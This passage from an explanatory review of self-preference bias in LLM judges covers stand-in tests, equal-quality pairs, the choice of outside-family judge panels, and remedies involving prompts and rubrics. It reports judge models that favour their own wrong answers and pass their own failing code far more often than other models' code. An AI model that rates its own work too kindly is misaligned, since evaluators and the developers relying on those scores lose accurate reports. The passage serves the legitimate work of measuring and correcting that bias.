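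Chen and colleagues also had judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, which lowered the rate of harmful self-preference. Models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. The improvement was larger in mathematics and programming than on the multiple-choice questions. The long-reasoning judges were different models built from the same bases, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the reasoning.

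The study shows that judges often choose their own wrong answers, but it doesn't show that they do so because the answers are their own. A judge that can't solve a problem might choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

### Another model's wrong answer as a stand-in

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They started with comparisons that the judge's own answer should have lost. For each one, they used other models' answers that had also lost to the same opponent as stand-ins. The judge compared its own answer with the opponent's, and then did the same for each stand-in.

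excess = probability of choosing its own losing answer − average probability of choosing a stand-in

The question and the opponent's answer stay the same, so the excess estimates how much more the judge favors its own losing answer than another model's losing answer. The following example is invented and uses four questions.

| Question | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Probability of choosing the stand-in | Excess (points) |
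|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| 3 | 40% | 42% | −2 |
| 4 | 50% | 39% | +11 |
| Average | 55% | 49% | +6 |

The judge chooses its own wrong answer 55% of the time, but it would have chosen another model's wrong answer 49% of the time. The 55% figure therefore overstates self-preference, because only 6 of those percentage points, or about 11% of the figure, depend on who wrote the answer.

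Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons in repeats of four earlier experiments, including those from Chen and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues, and *Beyond the Surface*. On average, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The original rates are measured from zero, even though a judge that picks at random would choose its own losing answer half the time. The 10.4% figure therefore means that most votes for a judge's own losing answers would also have gone to other losing answers, not that 90% of every published estimate of self-preference is wrong. A column contrast can have the same problem, because a judge that ranks at random will move its own poor answers up toward the middle. But random ranking can't explain why Claude Opus 5, in the medical study, raised answers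 that outside judges had already placed near the top.

The test also changes the apparent relationship between bias and model size. Roytburg and colleagues used the data from *Beyond the Surface* and had Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes compare their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over stand-ins (points) |
|---|---|---|
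| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

*Beyond the Surface* concluded that larger models are less biased. The middle column shows the same trend, but the smallest judges chose almost at random. When measured against stand-ins, the larger judges favored their own answers more than the smaller judges did. If successive generations follow the same pattern, a newer judge will make fewer mistakes overall but favor its own answers more.

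Some of the bias remained. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still favored their own wrong answers, including Llama-3.3-70B by 23.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.3. In mathematics, most judges had no significant excess, but Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20.0 points. That figure comes from only 20 examples, because the model got few problems wrong.

The test reversed the earlier finding for news summaries. GPT-4 was 17.8 points less likely to choose its own losing summaries than those of the stand-ins on one news collection, and 22.8 points less likely on the other. This may not show a bias against its own work, because the stand-ins were newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and their losing summaries may have been closer in quality to the winners. Another possible source of bias is that GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4, decided which summaries had lost.

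The same problem arises wherever quality is a matter of degree, because two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. Even two wrong answers to a factual question can differ, and a judge may choose its own because it accepts that particular error as correct, whoever wrote it. When Roytburg and colleagues used only stand-ins with the same wrong final answer as the judge, the average excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Accepting the error as correct may therefore explain part of the remaining bias in some judges.

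The team also retested having judges reason before giving a verdict and called the benefits inconsistent. With reasoning, the excess was lower for all five judges tested on MMLU and for four of the five in programming, but higher for three of the five in mathematics. These comparisons are rough because the sets of losing answers differed greatly in size. For Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics, the set had 28 examples without reasoning and 122 with it. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without making it less biased toward its own answers.

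### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for differences in quality by selecting answers that seemed equally good. Their paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, is the study that Tech Times reported. In it, 20 models each answered 100 open-ended questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

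Each of the 20 models then judged equal-quality pairs containing one of its own answers, in both orders. The Probabilistic Inclination Ratio (PIR) is the proportion of these pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. For the baseline, Null-PIR, the researchers used pairs written by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

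self-preference bias = PIR − Null-PIR

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest positive bias (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229). Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

The definition of Null-PIR suggests that subtracting it does not remove a judge's general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each answer in a baseline pair serves as the target in turn. If the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, it scores one hit and one miss, whatever its reason for preferring that answer. Null-PIR is therefore about half the rate at which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for sensitivity to order, but a judge that prefers long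 answers and also writes them will still appear to favor itself.

The claim that the answers are equally good is also uncertain. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for counting answers as equal. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. This agreement is respectable because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, but some labels may still be wrong. Two of the 20 models are also from the Gemma 3 series, which is related to Gemini.

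The researchers checked whether each model could judge at all. They called this ability discriminability and measured it by how often the model chose the better answer in 100 pairs where one answer was clearly better. Thirteen models reached 80%. Of these, six favored themselves, four underrated themselves and three were roughly neutral. Some reasoning models scored close to chance, including DeepSeek-R1 at 55%. The test required a single-letter verdict, which may not have suited them.

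Yang and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that stronger models have larger biases, although their introduction says this is often the case. They found no clear linear relation between bias and the quality of a model's answers, and the published figures for discriminability and bias have a correlation of only about 0.17. This doesn't contradict the result for Qwen2.5, which came from comparing different sizes within one series. Across developers, other differences between models could easily hide an effect of size.

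To reduce the bias, the team had four of the self-favoring judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. The bias fell by an average of 31.5%, and the judges remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was under 20%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before giving a single verdict was less effective and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

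### Choosing a method

For tasks with checkable answers, the stand-in test is the best starting point. An evaluator can measure family preference across generations by comparing how often a related judge accepts each generation's wrong answers with how often it accepts an outside model's wrong answers to the same questions. If these stand-ins contain the same errors, the comparison separates favoritism from a shared mistaken belief. The evaluator should still report the total number of wrong answers the judge accepts, because accepting a wrong answer inflates the score whatever the reason. The questions also have to be hard enough that the newest model gets more than a handful wrong.

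For open-ended tasks with human ratings, a regression like the one in *Play Favorites* makes better use of the data. It needs ratings for every generation and must estimate a separate bonus for each one, instead of a single bonus for the whole family. If people can rate only some of the answers, the evaluator should include answers from every generation, because the evaluator can't learn how a judge treats new answers from ratings of older ones.

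Where neither exists, a crossed design with outside judges from several families is the most practical choice. Equal-quality pairs can serve as a check if outside judges also compare them, which would help expose a general preference for style. Neither method can detect a preference that all the judges share, so even a small human sample is valuable. Yang and colleagues estimated that human ratings of their 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $77.81 for the AI scores. At the same rate, human ratings of 200 answers would cost $500 to $750.

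## Choosing judges from other model families

The methods described so far measure how much a related judge favors its family. An evaluator comparing model generations also has to decide which judges' scores will count. It makes sense to first list which models are related, then check which of the remaining judges are competent, choose how many to use, and fix the panel before anyone sees the results.

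### Listing the relations

For every generator and candidate judge, the list should give the developer, the model whose weights it started from, and any models whose outputs it was trained on. Training on outputs is easy to overlook, but it can lead to preference leakage between models from different companies.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of an AI dental hygiene coach, includes a short list of this kind. It shows separately whether each judge is related to the model under test and to the training data. Two judges, from the Qwen and Granite families, were related to the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was related only through the training data, so a list of developers would not have shown this relation. Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol had neither relation and served as controls.

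If a developer has not said whose outputs it trained on, the evaluator should record the relationship between the models as unknown rather than unrelated. With open models, the evaluator can look for hidden relationships by checking whether a judge assigns unusually high probability to one generator's answers, or whether the two models make the same mistakes.

Each generation needs its own entry, because a judge can be unrelated to the early models in a series but related to later ones. The evaluator should not use such a judge for any model in the series.

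### Checking that the judges can judge

The next step is to compare the remaining candidates' verdicts with trusted ones. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 718 conversations in which a user in crisis seeks support. Clinicians wrote criteria for a good reply in each conversation, and the judges marked each criterion as met or not met.

Three clinicians first marked replies to 75 of the conversations, about a tenth of the benchmark. The team then tried all 455 possible panels of three from 15 candidate judges and chose the one that agreed best with the clinicians, which was Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its agreement with the individual clinicians was 0.732 on Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), compared with 0.640 among the clinicians themselves.

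Llama 4 Maverick was the weakest of the 25 models on the benchmark, and its own replies met only 41% of the weighted criteria. It was still a useful judge, probably because checking a reply against written criteria is easier than writing a good one. A model's leaderboard rank is therefore a poor substitute for testing it as a judge.

The selection did not exclude related judges, and 11 of the 25 tested models came from a developer with a judge on the panel. An evaluator who wants outside judges has to remove the related ones first, then choose the most competent of the rest.

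### One judge or a panel

An early study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), found that a panel of three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement (kappa) was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. Its ranking of chatbots also correlated better with the ranking from human votes, at 0.917 against 0.817. The three models together cost about a seventh or an eighth as much as GPT-4.

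The panel's errors also varied less from one generator to another. On one set of harder questions, the gap between its accuracy scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across generators, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

Part of GPT-4's poor performance came from its instructions. When the team told it not to "overthink", its kappa on the first set of questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's members also judged models from their own families. On one set of questions, each judge overrated its own answers more than the other judges did. Pooling the three judges reduced this bias but did not remove it.

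*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much information a larger panel adds. Nine judges from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets, with the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known.

If nine judges made errors independently, a majority vote would correct most of them. But when one of these judges was wrong, the others were often wrong too. Kohli measured this by coding each verdict as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, and then calculating the correlation between each pair of judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ:

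effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of m independent judges has variance v/m. The average of n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that would be as precise as the n correlated ones.

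On RewardBench, the correlation ρ was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.60, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.44, or 2.27. On the inference questions, the panel was worth between 2.18 and 2.48 votes.

Using judges from different families did not solve the problem. On one dataset, the correlation between judges was only 0.047 higher within families than across them, and the most correlated pair (0.60) was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. On RewardBench, the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%, although an evaluator needs trusted labels to identify the best judge. When all nine judges agreed on an inference question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

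These results weaken the case for large panels but leave a good reason to use a small one. Effective votes measure how much judges' errors overlap, not whether those errors favor one family. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels many item-level errors, so a judge's systematic preference for one generator is the greater danger. That preference would be undetectable with a single outside judge. Three judges are enough to show whether one produces a different trend from the other two, and going from three to nine would add little.

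### Fixing the panel before the results

The choice of judges can change which model wins. In *Who Judges Matters*, a panel with one judge from the same family as one candidate disagreed with a family-balanced panel on the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, so even ordinary changes in membership have some effect.

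Competence tests usually leave several panels to choose from. The best of the 455 panels in *DistressBench* beat the second-best by only 0.001 in kappa, well within the margin of error. Leaving out one of the seven kinds of criteria dropped it to 14th place. An evaluator who saw the final scores first could pick whichever of these panels favored the model they preferred and still defend the panel as competent.

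Rein and colleagues used a fixed panel of three judges, then checked the results with a second panel of different judges. The second panel scored models 4.5 percentage points lower on average but ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on the three original judges, but weaker evidence that the panel didn't favor Google's models, because both panels included a Gemini judge.

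The evaluator should also decide in advance which comparison matters most, how to combine the judges' scores, and what to do if a judge refuses to answer. If the evaluator has to drop a judge later, they should report the result with and without it.

### Three rules for assigning judges

With a shared third-party panel, the same outside judges rate every generator, so their severity cancels.

A family-balanced panel includes the same number of judges from each competing family. Each family then gets a bonus from its own judges, and the bonuses cancel if they are equally large, but often they aren't. The balanced panel in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 an average of 4.39. Without each model's rating of itself, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, which reverses their order. A balanced panel also disadvantages any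 generator without a judge on the panel.

A leave-own-family-out rule drops only the suspect ratings, those a judge gives to its own family, and keeps the rest. But it gives each family a different set of judges.

Suppose families X, Y and Z each supply one generator and one judge. All three generators deserve a score of 70, and each judge adds 3 points to the score of its own family's generator. Judge X is lenient and adds 6 points to every score, while judge Z is harsh and subtracts 6.

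| Judge | Score for X | Score for Y | Score for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 79 | 76 | 76 |
| Y | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| Z | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Average of all three judges | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Average without own family's judge | 67 | 70 | 73 |

The balanced panel gets the comparison right because the bonuses are equal. Under the leave-own-family-out rule, three equally good models appear up to 6 points apart. Model Z comes first only because the harsh judge doesn't score it, and X comes last because the lenient judge doesn't score it. A single outside judge would have given all three the same score, however harsh it was.

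If the judges' leniencies average zero, as they do here, dropping a judge from a panel of n shifts its family's score by its leniency divided by n − 1, in the opposite direction. The error is smaller in larger panels. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate one another and excluded only the self-ratings. A judge one point more lenient than average would lower its own model's score by only 0.09 points. More lenient judges tended to receive lower scores (a correlation of −0.685). Excluding self-ratings contributes to this correlation, because a lenient judge raises every model's score except its own.

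Rein and colleagues had the same problem when they rescored each model without the judge from its own developer. Their original panel counted a criterion as met if two of three judges agreed, but with one judge removed, both remaining judges had to agree. This change alone lowered scores, most of all when the removed judge was lenient. Among models with no related judge, removing Llama lowered scores by 7.6 percentage points, removing Claude by 6.1 and removing Gemini by 2.3.

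As a result, Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 71.6% to 65.3%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell only from 68.9% to 67.0% and moved ahead. The team then subtracted how much removing each judge lowered unrelated models' scores. Almost none of either model's drop remained, and the team found no family advantage anywhere on the panel. Without this correction, a reader could easily have taken the new ranking as proof that the Claude judge had favored its family.

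Rankings cause a further problem, because a judge that moves its own family up must move rivals down. Suppose three models are equally good, so fair judges give each an average rank of 2. Judge X always ranks its own model first, which leaves Y and Z with an average rank of 2.5 from that judge. If the evaluator drops every model's rating of itself, X gets a fair average of 2 from the other two judges, but Y and Z each average (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25. X still benefits from its own judge's favoritism. Pairwise win rates can have the same problem.

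The rule does less harm to absolute scores within one family, because the same judges rate every generation. It is useful as a check after correcting for the judges' severity. For the main comparison, a shared third-party panel is better wherever competent outside judges exist, and a balanced panel is the fallback.

### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether family B improved faster than family A over three generations each. Judges from families C, D and E have no known relation to either and have passed a competence test. The newest models from A and B also act as judges, but only to measure their bias.

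All five judges rate the answers of all six generators to the same 300 questions, without model names and in random order. That makes 9,000 ratings. The comparison uses the 5,400 from the outside judges, and the other 3,600 show how the related judges differ from them. The invented average scores are:

| Judge | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Gain, A | Gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
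| C | 62 | 66 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 8 | 10 |
| D | 60 | 63 | 68 | 58 | 63 | 67 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 55 | 60 | 63 | 53 | 58 | 64 | 8 | 11 |
| Outside average | 59 | 63 | 67 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 8 | 10 |
| A (bias only) | 59 | 64 | 70 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
| B (bias only) | 59 | 63 | 67 | 59 | 64 | 69 | 8 | 10 |

The outside judges differ in severity, but B gained more under all three, by 2, 1 and 3 points, or 2 points on average.

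The two related judges are biased in different ways. Judge A's scores for family B match the outside average, but it adds 0, 1 and 3 points to the three generations of its own family. With judge A alone, the evaluator would have concluded that family A improved faster. Judge B adds 2 points to every generation of its own family, so it measures both families' gains correctly but ranks B3 above A3, which the outside judges rated equal. Averaging all five judges would have reduced family B's advantage in improvement from 2 points to 1.4.

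The evaluator should calculate each judge's gains before averaging them. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator should resample whole questions, keeping all six answers to a question and all their ratings together. Treating the three judges' ratings as independent would make the interval too narrow, for the reason Kohli's formula shows. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with each outside judge removed in turn. In this example, B's advantage is 2 points without C, 2.5 without D and 1.5 without E.

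A published report should include the list of relations, the exact judge versions and prompts, the competence results, and every judge's scores for every generation. Readers can then recalculate the trend without a judge they distrust. If the judges compare answers in pairs, the report should also say how often swapping the order of the answers changed the winner.

### When disagreement should stop a conclusion

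There is no established threshold for how much judges may disagree about a trend. A reasonable rule is to withhold a claim if a competent outside judge finds the opposite trend with a confidence interval that excludes zero, or if removing any one judge reverses the result.

Suppose judge E had given B3 a score of 59 instead of 64. Family B's gain from that judge would be 6 points, less than A's 8. The panel's average gain would still be slightly higher for B (8.3 points) than for A (8), but the averages would hide the judges' disagreement about which family improved faster. The evaluator should then leave that question open and read the answers on which E's scores differ most from the other judges' scores. All three judges' scores would still support the claim that both families improved.

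Disagreement about the size of a gain is less serious than disagreement about its direction. One judge may use more of the scale than another and so report larger gains for every family. If the judges agree on the direction, the evaluator can publish the range of gains instead of a single figure.

Even full agreement can't rule out a preference that all the outside judges share, such as one for longer answers.

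### Whether another family makes a better auditor

An evaluator can ask a second model to check the first judge's reasoning instead of averaging several judges. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the second model should come from a different family. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people or leading experts preferred a certain option, an irrelevant remark about that option, or the user's own opinion. The second model, called the auditor, saw the first model's reasoning and answer and then gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage correct on 200 questions for each cue, with the average across cues in the last column.

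| Setup | Majority view | Expert view | Distraction | User's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 7B, audited by Qwen 72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 72B, audited by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 72B, audited by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 72B, audited by MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
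| Qwen 72B, audited by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 72B, audited by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

Wang and colleagues give only limited evidence for their conclusion that auditing within one family is not enough. GPT-4o did better than the same-family auditor on three of the four cues, but it was the only one of five outside auditors with a higher average. The comparison varies model size as well as family, because the same-family chain starts with the much smaller Qwen 7B. Wang and colleagues tested only one such chain and published no confidence intervals.

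The results are more informative about competence. Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate of the nine models when answering alone with the majority cue, at 87.5%, but it was right only 40% of the time when auditing Qwen's reasoning. GPT-4o was a good auditor for most cues but slightly harmful when the user stated an opinion. GLM-5 was the best auditor for that cue. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose an auditor for each type of cue, accuracy on separate test questions was 88.4%, compared with 80.5% for Qwen alone. An evaluator can't assume a model will audit well just because it comes from another family or resists the same bias when working alone.

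The test covered misleading cues, not self-preference. An outside auditor might correct a judge's bias toward its own model family more reliably than it corrects errors caused by such cues, but that would need a separate test.

### When only relatives can follow the answers

The main objection to outside judges is that they may not be able to assess the answers they are given. If one developer's newest model is well ahead of its rivals, related models may be the only ones able to check its hardest proofs or programs. An outside judge might then miss subtle errors or mark down correct answers it can't verify.

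Whether a competent judge related to the models being compared is better than a weaker, unrelated one depends partly on the purpose of the evaluation. Suppose, as in the earlier example of missed errors, that an old model makes 100 errors, a new one makes 60, and no judge flags a correct answer by mistake.

| Judge | Errors flagged, old model | Errors flagged, new model | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
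| Perfect judge | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Related judge, misses 20% and then 40% | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| Outside judge, misses 60% both times | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Outside judge, misses 60% and then 75% | 40 | 15 | 62.5% |

The related judge is better for finding the new model's errors, because it catches 36 of them while the steady outside judge catches 24. For measuring progress, the steady outside judge is better, even though it is less competent, because its miss rate doesn't change. But an outside judge that misses a larger share of errors as the answers get harder, as in the last row, is worse than the related judge for both purposes.

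The evaluator therefore needs to know how each judge's miss rate changes between generations. The evaluator can measure this by including questions that have an answer key or a program that tests the answer, and hiding the key from the judges. Margalit and colleagues used two such sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the scores models received from their peers correlated at 0.904 with their true accuracy, while the scores they gave themselves correlated at 0.538. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.873. These figures describe a whole ranking of 12 models, so they do not show whether the judges could assess the newest one accurately.

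An evaluator who knows a biased judge's miss rate for a generation can still use that judge by correcting its error count. In the table, the related judge flagged 36 of the new model's errors and missed 40%, so the true number is 36/0.6 = 60. The correction is less accurate when the checkable questions differ from the rest of the test, because a judge that can check a calculation may still misjudge an essay.

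When there is no answer key, the evaluator can have experts rate a sample. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 ratings of ten models' diagnoses, too many for its medical experts. The study used a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to rate all the diagnoses, then compared and calibrated the panel against 300 expert scores. Agreement was generally good, but the panel was consistently stricter than the experts. If the evaluator is measuring a trend, the expert sample should again cover every generation.

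A small random sample may contain too few errors to be useful. If the new model gets 6% of its answers wrong, a random sample of 200 will include only about 12 errors, not enough to distinguish a judge that misses 40% of errors from one that misses 60%. The evaluator can send more of the hard or disputed answers to the experts, as long as the experts also see some that every judge approved and the calculation adjusts for the uneven sampling.

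Choosing judges that make different errors can also help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two effective votes on language-inference questions. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six for individual accuracy, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate because the judges removed had largely duplicated one another. These gains are small, and finding such swaps requires trusted labels, but they show that adding a somewhat less accurate outside judge need not make a panel less accurate.

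None of these checks fully resolves the objection when neither the outside judges nor the available experts can assess an answer. The evaluator can still publish the related judge's scores for such answers separately and state the relation. Claims about how much the family has improved should then be based on the questions whose answers someone else could check.

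## Changing the prompt, the rubric or the scores of a related judge

When only a related judge can assess the answers, an evaluator can try to make it fairer by changing its instructions, replacing its overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no criteria (a rubric), or correcting its scores afterwards.

In the medical study, hiding the models' names or removing the scoring criteria barely changed the bias. Having the judge give separate verdicts on several dimensions helped more in the test by Yang and colleagues.

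### Telling the judge to consider only the content

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested an explicit instruction on résumés. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. Each AI model read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. A judge then saw two summaries for the same person in random order, its own and one by the job seeker or another model, and chose the stronger one.

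The researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They used a regression to adjust for features such as length, tone, grammar and how closely a summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people each compare 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them.

After the statistical adjustment, GPT-4o's self-preference against human writers was 82 percentage points. If its summary and the job seeker's had the same measured features, GPT-4o would choose its own 91% of the time and the job seeker's 9%. The table shows the gap between these rates before and after two remedies.

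| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction told the judge to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. It cut Llama's bias by 62% but DeepSeek's by only 17%. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o would still choose its own summary about 80% of the time.

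For the majority vote, the researchers added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, that had shown little self-preference. The paper's introduction gives a range of 17% to 63% for the reductions from both remedies, but its results table lists a 71% reduction for Llama with voting.

Voting may have reduced the judge's bias partly by adding noise. Two voters who flipped coins would agree half the time and outvote the judge with a random choice, which would halve its bias. Two small models that tended to make the same arbitrary choices would outvote the judge more often and reduce its bias further. When these models compared their own summaries with human ones, neither who wrote the summaries nor the measured text features explained much of their choices. If those choices were close to random, voting would also have hidden real differences in quality.

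The bias affected simulated hiring in 24 occupations, where ten résumés competed for four interviews. Candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than those who submitted human-written summaries.

Some of this advantage may be deserved. The AI models wrote from the whole résumé, and in the paper's first example they listed the job seeker's degree and languages, while the job seeker wrote mostly about wanting a customer service job. The regression may not fully capture such differences. The judges also favored their own summaries where the human raters preferred the job seeker's, but this check covered few pairs.

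The bias was much weaker when both summaries came from AI models. DeepSeek favored its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama's and 12 points over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had no clear preference between its own summaries and Llama's and preferred DeepSeek's to its own, while Llama showed little self-preference against either. Measured against the human verdicts, none of these comparisons showed a statistically significant bias. The large bias against human text could therefore be mostly a general preference for AI writing. Xu and colleagues tested the remedies only against human text, so we don't know how well they would work when a judge compares two model generations.

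### Examples in the prompt and reworded answers

An earlier remedy, described in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024), put corrected examples in the judge's prompt. The researchers first measured how strongly the judge overrated text to which a language model assigned high probability. They then took the eight examples that showed this bias most clearly and replaced the judge's scores with human ones. When the judges graded sentences written from structured data, the correlation between probability and overrating fell from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5.

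The judges also agreed more closely with people afterwards. But the method needs human ratings, and the study measured how much judges favor probable text, not how much they favor their own answers. An evaluator tracking a model series would also have to decide whether examples from an old generation still represent the new one.

The evaluator can instead change the answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But the bias returned when they removed the stylistic differences more completely. They suggest that a judge can recognize its own work from its meaning as well as its wording. The bias could also persist because the judge and the answer share the same errors.

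### How bias enters a yes-or-no criterion

A judge can favor its own answers even when it grades with a rubric, which seems to leave less room for taste. If the criterion is "no commas", an answer either meets it or doesn't, but a judge can still overlook a comma. It shows self-preference if it overlooks more commas in its own answers than in other models' answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured these false passes for 12 models, using criteria that a program could check:

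false-pass rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all failed criteria

bias ratio = false-pass rate for own answers / average false-pass rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a set of simple writing instructions such as to avoid commas, most ratios were close to 1, and only two judges were clearly above it.

The bias was much larger on LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that a computer program had to pass. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models, which gives a bias ratio of about 20. It also wrongly passed about 22% of the tests that GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, had failed, roughly 12 times the average for unrelated models. When GPT-oss-120B was the judge, its bias ratio for its own programs was about 6. The remaining judges were far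 less biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias ratio for its own programs was 1.78, and Qwen 3 235B's was 0.83.

Despite the ratio of 20, the effect on GPT-5's score is small because it failed only about 6% of the tests. These false passes would raise its score by a little over 2 percentage points. The same kind of error would raise an unrelated model's score by less than half a point on average.

Some of the gap also arises because stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three other strong models on tests that both models had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. This control is still imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. When judging, GPT-5 may also repeat the mistaken reasoning that produced its program.

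A majority vote of judges from five families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so much of the remaining excess probably came from errors that the other judges also missed. Greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

### Rubrics that require judgment

The team also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. These had no answer key, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the standard. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear bias when scoring themselves.

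Self-preference was strongest on criteria from conversations about communication, emergency referrals and global health, although the estimate for communication was very uncertain. Criteria that described a fault, such as excessive length, were slightly more vulnerable to self-preference than those that described a merit.

On IFEval, dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed reduced the bias. This is risky with a subjective rubric, because the disputed criteria may be the ones that separate two good models. Pombal and colleagues also found that open models showed much more self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric. But rubrics were not clearly better than asking for a single score, so the main benefit may come from avoiding direct comparison.

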